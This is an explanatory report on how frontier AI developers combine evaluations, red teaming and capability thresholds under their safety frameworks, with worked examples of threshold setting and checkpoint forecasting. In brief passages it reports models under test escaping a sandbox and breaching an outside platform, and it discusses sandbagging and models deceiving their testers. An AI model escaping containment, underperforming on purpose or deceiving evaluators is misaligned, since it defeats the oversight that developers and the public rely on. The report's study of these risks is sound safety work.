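# Joining Capability Assessment, Evaluations and Internal Red Teaming for Frontier AI Models Before AGI

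## The three activities and the plan to join them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers test them for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers want to know early whether a model has these abilities, because safeguards take time to build and a dangerous model can do damage before any customer uses it. Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that state which abilities they look for and what they will do if they find one.

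In October 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, to bring together the different kinds of specialists who do this work. The team would "tightly connect capability assessment, evaluations, and internal red teaming" for models ranging from OpenAI's next ones to those with "AGI-level capabilities" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). It would track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt on their own. It would also write a policy on how to measure models, what protective actions to take, and who would be accountable.

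OpenAI did not say what problem a closer connection would solve. It is probably one that other large organisations also have, in which separate groups work on separate questions. One group forecasts what the next model will be able to do, another builds tests, and a third attacks the model. The testers report a score and the attackers report a list of successful attacks, but nobody has agreed beforehand which score or attack would mean that the model needs stronger protection. Connecting the groups means having them all help determine whether the model has reached a level of ability at which the company has promised to act.

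### One model, looked at in three ways

An *evaluation* is a structured, repeatable test that yields a score. In *red teaming*, people or other models carry out open-ended adversarial probing of a model to find out what it can do or to find ways its safeguards fail. *Capability assessment* is the judgement, from all the evidence, of whether the model has a given dangerous ability.

OpenAI's work on the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, includes all three activities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes an evaluation called ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and must turn each flaw into a working attack. An automatic grader checks for up to 16 marks of progress. Astra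 scored 100%, but OpenAI treated the score with caution because the model may have seen some of these old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw and instead exploited a different one that it recalled from memory.

For the probing, OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, told it to find unknown flaws and break in, and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI calls this an "expert-led assessment", but it is red teaming of the kind that looks for abilities. It produced a break-in rather than a score, and a fixed test would probably have missed that the first attack was easier than it looked.

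The assessment came last and drew on mixed evidence. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, had seen Astra break both a browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. The system card gives no formula for combining these findings. OpenAI weighed them and concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels of danger in its policy.

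### The stages of a model's life

All of this happens at particular points in a model's development. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data and picks up most of its general knowledge. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's models learn at this stage to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and notice their own mistakes. Throughout development, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Each test runs on a particular checkpoint, so its result applies directly to that copy and only by inference to later ones.

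*Internal deployment* begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, often well before the public can. *Release* may itself come in steps. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI now sorts its precautions along the same lines: in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, the headings run from containing models in sandboxes during research, through testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal deployment, to protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment. Alignment is the matter of whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend.)

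A developer who tests only just before release will miss some of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, with no customer involved, had escaped from a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Before using Astra more widely inside the company, it also added alignment tests that the model had to pass and a period of restricted use. Testing is still needed after release, because a developer may later let customers train the model further or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and either step can change what people can do with it.

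### What "AGI-level" means, and the nearest thing to a measure of it

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model with AGI-level capabilities, then, matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. This is very hard to test, because "most" work covers thousands of occupations, few of which anyone has turned into scored tasks, and because people disagree about how much independence a system needs before it counts as doing the work itself.

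The term "AGI" remains so loose that no test result could have settled whether Astra qualified when it launched. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no AGI threshold. The closest equivalent is its Critical level for AI self-improvement, which represents fully automated AI research and development. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it can produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that equal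 progress took about twenty weeks in 2024.

The second condition includes a measure of time, which makes it the nearest thing to a measurable stand-in for AGI, but it is still awkward to use. A developer could confirm it only after several months of faster progress, and would also have to show that the model caused the speed-up, when laboratories also keep buying more computing power. OpenAI makes the same reservation about a simpler figure in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how far its own research has been automated. Its researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power has also grown a good deal. The condition also covers only AI research. A system might master that and still be poor at much other work, though many people expect that it would not stay poor for long.

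As of September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI rated Astra below even the lower "High" level for self-improvement, which seems slightly inconsistent with its president's remark about AGI in the same week.

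### From announcement to procedure

The policy promised in October 2023 appeared on 18 December under a new name, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In it, OpenAI pledged to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, nearly the same words it had used for the team's task. Madry moved to other work at OpenAI in 2024, but the company kept the framework and published version 2 on 15 April 2025.

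OpenAI changed the list of dangers in that version. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of a broader category called "model autonomy". It made nuclear and radiological threats and self-replication subjects for further research. It removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But when OpenAI held a public contest in 2023 for overlooked risks, roughly 70% of entrants stressed the danger that its models would make malicious people more persuasive.

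OpenAI also cut its risk levels to two, High and Critical, because it found that "low" and "medium" played no part in its work. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The change in Version 2 that matters for the plan to "tightly connect" the three activities is in how evidence passes from tests to decision-makers. There are two kinds of capability test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" are slower, and their stated purpose is to check whether the automated tests are right. They include red teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report. A group of OpenAI leaders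 called the Safety Advisory Group reads it, asks for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group then reviews a Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation to the company's top leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees those decisions.

So in version 2 the three activities have a common question and a common reader, but they don't carry equal weight. Every model that the framework covers must go through the automated tests, while the red team comes in when the advisory group asks for it. If all the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may stop there, and an ability that the automated tests missed may not be examined further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company relies on automation because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without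 a major new training run, and expert studies cannot keep up.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the outside reviewer ailabwatch thought version 2 was clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, and credited OpenAI for covering misaligned models in internal use. It also called the document underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The criticism seems fair, since the standard that safeguards must meet, "sufficiently minimize", has no number attached.

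In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. On 7 August the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Within two weeks it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It released Astra in September with that rating, under the 2025 definition, and had not published version 3 by early December.

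Other developers have similar frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023 and revised several times since, also ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's practice. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and relies on regular testing to give warning before a model reaches one.

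Names and details differ from company to company, but the work runs through much the same steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm | Capability thresholds in words; indicative thresholds as test scores |
| Choose checkpoints | Training plans, forecasts, cheap measurements during training | A schedule of which copies of the model to test, and when |
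| Run evaluations | A checkpoint, often in a variant that rarely refuses requests, with good tools and ample computing power | Scores to compare with the indicative thresholds |
| Red-team the model and run human trials | The model, experts, and the doubts that the scores leave open | Demonstrated abilities, gaps in safeguards, estimates of how much the model helps people |
| Combine the results | Scores, red-team findings, trial results, known weaknesses of each | A judgement on each capability threshold |
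| Check for different behaviour under test | Test transcripts and the model's written reasoning | A corrected judgement, or a wider margin of doubt |
| Decide | The judgement on capabilities and the evidence on safeguards | Permission to train further, use internally or release, with conditions, or a halt |
| Let outsiders check | Access to the model and to the developer's reports | Independent findings that can confirm or contradict the developer's |

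## Writing thresholds and deriving tests from them

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers describe it in words, for example as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Nobody can test for that directly, because the full experiment would mean making the weapon. Developers therefore work backwards from the event they fear to something they can score, and each step makes the score a slightly weaker measure of the ability they care about.

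### From a feared event to a score

The work starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might use a model to cause severe harm, and how. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among the large AI companies, developers usually pick a broad area of risk first, then write detailed scenarios with specialists in that area, using past cases and forecasts of what models will be able to do.

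A hypothetical laboratory is worried about cyberattacks. It first names an actor, a group of five criminals who can program but have never broken into a well-run network, and who have $50,000 and six months. It then names the harm, thousands of deaths caused by the group disabling hospitals and utilities in many cities at once.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave the actor vague, so nobody can compare their results or tell which danger the results concern. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes before any test: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plan before a trial. The actor's attributes can change how much a model adds. If the laboratory's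 criminals had $10 million, they could perhaps hire the expertise they lack, and a model that supplied it would add less.

Next, the laboratory lists the steps of the attack. The group must get into one computer, spread from there to the rest of the network, stay unnoticed, and do damage in many places at once. Security experts then identify the *bottleneck*, the step that stops this group today. Suppose they conclude that the group can buy stolen passwords and destructive software, but cannot get from one compromised computer to control of a competently defended network.

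The laboratory defines its capability threshold as the point at which the model can take over a reasonably well-defended company network from a single compromised computer, without a skilled person directing it. As a measurable proxy, the laboratory builds a suite of 200 tasks. In each task, the model starts on one machine in a practice network and must reach a marked file on another, and a program checks whether it did. The laboratory sets its indicative threshold at 60%, or 120 tasks solved.

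The Forum calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. Its example is a lack of practical laboratory skill, which experts may think holds back a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If a model cannot supply that skill, the developer can argue that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. But the argument fails if the experts picked the wrong step, or if the model opens a route around the obstacle that nobody had listed.

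For models well behind the frontier, the Forum describes comparing the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, which is less resource-intensive. When no clear bottleneck remains, developers can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model. This takes much more work, but they no longer have to guess which step matters.

### Why 60%, and what another line would cost

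The laboratory needs a reason for 60%. One way to get one is to hire 20 security professionals and have each of them attempt both the suite and a live exercise, in which they must take over a realistic company network from one machine. Suppose ten succeed in the exercise and ten fail. The laboratory can then see how well each possible line would have sorted them:

| Line | Tasks solved | False alarms: failed the exercise but reached the line | Misses: passed the exercise but fell below the line |
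|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 60% | 120 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 70% | 140 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The 60% line misclassifies three people, and the other two lines misclassify five each. That is some reason to choose 60%, but it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. After a false alarm, the laboratory spends some weeks of expert time on a model that turns out to lack the ability, whereas after a miss it may release a model that can do the damage.

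If a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss a penalty of *k*, and 20 future models divide the same way as the professionals, the total penalty is 5 with the line at 50%, 2 + *k* at 60%, and 1 + 4*k* at 70%. The 60% line has the lowest penalty only when *k* is between one third and three. If a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should choose 50%, and most people would put the ratio far higher than three.

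So the laboratory can defend a 60% threshold only if something else catches the models it misses. Say a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but the red team already spends a few days on every model and would notice nine in ten of the misses. The expected harm from a miss then falls from 20 to 2. The totals become 5, 4 and 9, and 60% again has the lowest total. This is a practical reason to connect tests with red teaming, because the right alert threshold depends on what the red team does with models that score below it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the experts come in when the advisory group asks for them, and a laboratory with that arrangement should probably set its threshold lower.

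All of this assumes that the score reflects the model's full ability, which takes separate work to bring out.

### What OpenAI tracks, and its two levels

A developer cannot do this for every conceivable danger. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
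- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the framework's definition of "severe".
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The second criterion keeps a dangerous ability off the main list if nobody knows how to measure it, however bad it might be. OpenAI puts such abilities into "Research Categories" and promises to study them further. These abilities include acting for long periods without human direction and *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

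For each of the three areas that it does track, OpenAI defines two thresholds:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond unlimited use of 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the gravest US class; or, connected to equipment, it completes the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
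| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human intervention; or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
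| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research: it is a superhuman research agent, or it brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |

A model at the High level makes known dangers more likely or more frequent, while one at the Critical level creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

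The rows need different kinds of evidence. The High level in biology compares people who have the model with people who have only older tools, so the most direct test is a trial with people. In cybersecurity, both levels mostly concern what the model does by itself, so automated tasks are a good test. The High level for self-improvement concerns the output of a whole company, which no set of tasks measures directly.

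Some of the wording is also vague. OpenAI does not state how many novices must succeed before the help is "meaningful". If a model raised their success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the danger would grow tenfold, even though 99% would still fail. OpenAI also does not say how many hardened systems count as "many", so its experts could not have settled GPT-6 Astra's rating simply by counting a broken browser and operating-system kernel.

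### How Anthropic rewrote two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Between the February report and this one, the company rewrote two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models.

One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. On 2 April, version 3.1 replaced this with two criteria, either of which is enough. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would expect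 without significant help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much AI help.

Anthropic's illustration of "double the rate" starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Suppose that research has become harder, so that progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate, and progress would be fast enough for the April wording. The July wording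 would require 81-fold progress. Anthropic intended this result, explaining that if progress is steady, the trend may well continue without speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

The other rewritten threshold concerns new biological and chemical weapons. In February it covered AI that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of 26 May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now limits such work. To meet it, a model would have to enable a well-funded team to do, from design to use, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so the threshold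 now covers less destructive weapons but requires a much more capable model.

### Learning, or moving the line

There is a good case that Anthropic was learning. The February wording didn't settle what to conclude if AI speeds up research that is otherwise slowing down, and the company published its answer with its reasons. It had corrected an early guess before, in October 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had chosen that trigger partly to have some threshold while it worked out the threats, and later concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not justify the safeguards. A rule against ever relaxing thresholds would give developers good reason not to write strict ones.

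METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the reasoning in the February report's section on automated research. It published a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

The case that Anthropic moved the threshold is stronger for weapons than for research. In February the company acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang recounts. Three months later it changed the threshold. The August report stated that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. "Significant uplift" is very close to the February wording, "significantly help", under which Anthropic would probably have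 had to say that its models might already meet the threshold.

Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. That description is hard to accept because the change can reverse the verdict on the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the new wording on research harder to parse but fine. On weapons, thezvi accepted that the main scenario is a model replacing scarce experts, but worried that Anthropic now considers only that scenario.

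Developers first presented these policies as "if-then" commitments, in which they agreed on the response before anyone knew which model would trigger it. thezvi now expects any frontier laboratory to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. If so, the outcome depends on the developer's judgement at the time, which the commitments were meant to constrain. Anthropic also weakened the commitments attached to its thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of the company's former unilateral commitments became recommendations to the whole industry.

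The change to the research threshold looks more like a fix. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks AI is speeding up progress but has not yet doubled it.

### Kasirzadeh's objections, two years on

Some of this trouble was foreseeable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treated the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk, so Anthropic inferred it from observable evidence such as test scores and red-team findings. Such an instrument needs validity (it measures what it is supposed to measure) and reliability (different people using it get the same answer). Kasirzadeh found six problems.

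Two of these points concerned the definition of a catastrophe as something that a single AI model directly causes. Several models, each below the threshold, might be dangerous together, and a model might contribute to a disaster through a long chain of causes. Anthropic has since partly addressed both points. Its research threshold covers its models collectively and the overall pace of progress. The harm Anthropic describes is indirect, because faster research could upset the balance of power between states. These policies still largely omit combinations of models from different companies. OpenAI's fifth criterion also excludes harms that build up slowly while people could still reverse them.

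Kasirzadeh also objected that Anthropic had left its higher safety levels open-ended and had not justified its numbers. Anthropic mostly responded by removing specifics. In October 2024 it dropped a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones because the science could not support such an exact figure. In 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels and relied instead on developers making a "strong argument" for safety. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, which is the reliability problem Kasirzadeh raised. The policy gives no derivation for its newer numbers, such as the factor of five in cost.

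The fifth objection was that red teaming has basic limits. Simulated attacks and trials with people now supplement it, though they have their own problems.

The last objection was that nobody was accountable for a false negative, a dangerous model wrongly classed as safe. Anthropic now has a channel for anonymous staff reports and rules for outside review. But the rules require outside review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report has significant redactions. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, that mistake also removes the requirement for outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request a review, but it did not do so for the August report.

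### Thresholds for abilities that no model has shown

The invented laboratory could set its cutoff because it found ten people who had the ability in question. But people are imperfect stand-ins for a model. A professional who solves 60% of the tasks can usually plan a whole attack, while a model might reach the same score by recalling many published tricks and then fail to carry out an attack on a real network. For an ability that no person has, such as superhuman research, there is nobody to calibrate on.

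With CoBench, Anthropic has tried to set an indicative threshold for something no model has yet done. The model must find the root causes of problems that arose inside the company and that staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would represent a model able to replace its research staff. According to thezvi, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and Claude Mythos 5 50.3%. Yet Anthropic described Mythos 5 at its launch as the most capable model it had trained. If a more capable model can score 4.5 points lower, a result near 85% would be hard to interpret. Finding the cause of a known problem is also only part of research, and a model could excel at it without being good at choosing what to work on.

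The comparisons in these definitions get harder to make over time. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures it against a world with only the best models of 2023. Fewer people now work with only those tools, so a fair comparison group has to give up tools they use every day. For its research threshold, Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would be if its staff had no AI help, but no group of its researchers works without it. Anthropic has admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

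Tests can also stop measuring progress as models improve. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in ability, just as the company says AI makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

One remedy is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning, and it most fears an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The margin is thinner than those figures suggest, because at the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's illustration, the warning comes at two years of progress in one, and a thousandfold scaleup takes only a little over three. If research speeds itself up, a laboratory could reach the thousandfold scaleup before it had finished measuring the doubling.

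## Choosing which training runs and checkpoints to test

A large developer trains many models and saves many checkpoints of each. It cannot have experts spend weeks testing every checkpoint, so it needs a way to identify those that might have crossed a capability threshold, and preferably to spot models before they cross one.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a series of filters that developers use to choose which training runs and checkpoints to test. The first is computing power. Some developers exempt models from dangerous-capability tests if their training used fewer than a set number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. They make exceptions to this cutoff for specialised models, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences.

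This compute cutoff is easy to apply, but it now misses many models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A developer that set its cutoff at 10²⁶ would have exempted most of them from testing.

For the second filter, researchers and testers review the planned runs together for signs of a large jump in ability. They ask whether the model will be a major launch in the company's best product line, how much compute it will get, and whether it uses a new design or algorithm that gets more out of the same compute. If they expect it to be much more capable than existing models, they may work out the threats before training starts, and then add safeguards, monitor the run more closely or change the training data. This filter relies on the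 developer's own guess about how capable a model will be before it is trained.

Once training is under way, developers can use *leading indicators* to decide which checkpoints to test. These are easy-to-run measurements, such as scores on automated benchmarks, that can be early signs of a jump in ability. The Forum reports that some developers have begun to build dashboards that show them in real time. Tasks with partial credit are useful because a model may complete more and more steps of a hard task before it can finish one. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason to investigate, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

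Runs that stand out go on to the slower tests. Comparing a model with an older one takes days. Testing a model near a threshold for a bottleneck skill takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the testers find something worrying.

### Risks that exist before release

Some tests can wait until shortly before release. For example, the five criminals in the invented laboratory's threat model have little money and no access to the laboratory's systems, so they cannot use the model until it is released to the public.

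The Forum lists three kinds of ability that can be dangerous sooner. A model that can act on its own might do something unexpected inside the laboratory. A model that can deceive its testers might undermine later tests. And if an ability would be valuable to a sophisticated adversary, such as a state, that adversary might steal the model's weights during training.

The same hacking ability can therefore have two deadlines. The deadline is the release date if the threat is misuse by criminals, but it is the day the ability appears if the threat is a state stealing the weights or the model breaking out by itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

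Developers also have more time if they can undo a release. They can restrict a model that runs on their own servers, which helps with harms that grow gradually but not much with sudden, severe ones.

### What a developer can forecast

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a short chunk of text. Its *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next in a body of text. A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

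When a developer keeps the same training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The developer can fit the curve to small runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

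The curve is less useful when the method changes. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed to growing evidence that progress from larger pretraining runs was ending, and warned of serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. Pretraining progress at OpenAI then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures the company had published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

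The explanation may be fairly ordinary. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. OpenAI also attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment, and only part of it to automation. But even if this is right, anyone who extended the old trend in 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026.

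Forecasting what a model will be able to do at a given loss is harder still. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, matches abilities to the loss at which each appeared. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at 0.99, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded to one at about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki says none of these levels was obvious in advance (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

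Developers can also forecast ability directly from its past trend, without using loss. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. On newer models, it found a doubling about every three and a half months, or tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A one-year forecast at the old rate would have been too low by a factor of three, and a two-year forecast by a factor of nine.

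Forecasts for work outside benchmarks may err in the other direction and overstate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The two errors don't cancel out, because they apply to different kinds of tasks. Real work mostly doesn't consist of the tidy, program-scored tasks used in benchmarks.

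Anthropic has had one good forecast and one bad one from the same trend line. It fits a straight line to its models' scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The line fitted to models up through Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored one point above it, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at about half a year's normal progress in two months. A trend seems to work best for small updates, where a forecast is least needed.

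A test may also be too small to reveal rare behaviours. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it. If the model handled a million tasks a day, it would do this about ten times a day.

### A schedule for the invented laboratory

The invented laboratory saves three checkpoints of a new model, each trained with twice the compute of the one before, and they score 20%, 30% and 42% on its cyber suite. It wants to know when the model will reach the 60% alert line.

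Extending the percentages in a straight line would eventually give a score above 100%, so the laboratory converts them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A score of 20% is one success for every four failures, so its log-odds are ln(1/4), or −1.39. On this scale the two steps between checkpoints are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.52, and the laboratory assumes each further doubling will add 0.53.

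Suppose also that it trains at a steady rate and saved the first checkpoint after two weeks:

| Point in training | Compute (first checkpoint = 1) | Week | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Second checkpoint | 2 | 4 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Third checkpoint | 4 | 8 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Fourth checkpoint (forecast) | 8 | 16 | 55% | 0.21 |
| Alert line (forecast) | 10.3 | 21 | 60% | 0.41 |
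| Fifth checkpoint (forecast) | 16 | 32 | 68% | 0.74 |

The line is 0.73 above the third checkpoint. Reaching it should take about 1.4 more doublings of compute, or 2.6 times as much as the third checkpoint used. The model should reach the line late in week 21.

If the laboratory needs four weeks to hire experts and two weeks for them to test the model, it must start hiring in week 15 to have their findings by the time the model reaches the line. The fourth checkpoint won't exist yet, so the laboratory must commit the money based on three scores, the highest of which is 42%.

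With only three scores, the forecast is uncertain. The model reaches the line in week 18 if each doubling adds 0.63, and in week 26 if it adds 0.43. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why the testing interval matters. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and also every three months. Counting from the third checkpoint, the compute rule alone would require the next test in week 32, eleven weeks after the model reached the line. The three-month rule would require one in about week 21, just as the model reached it.

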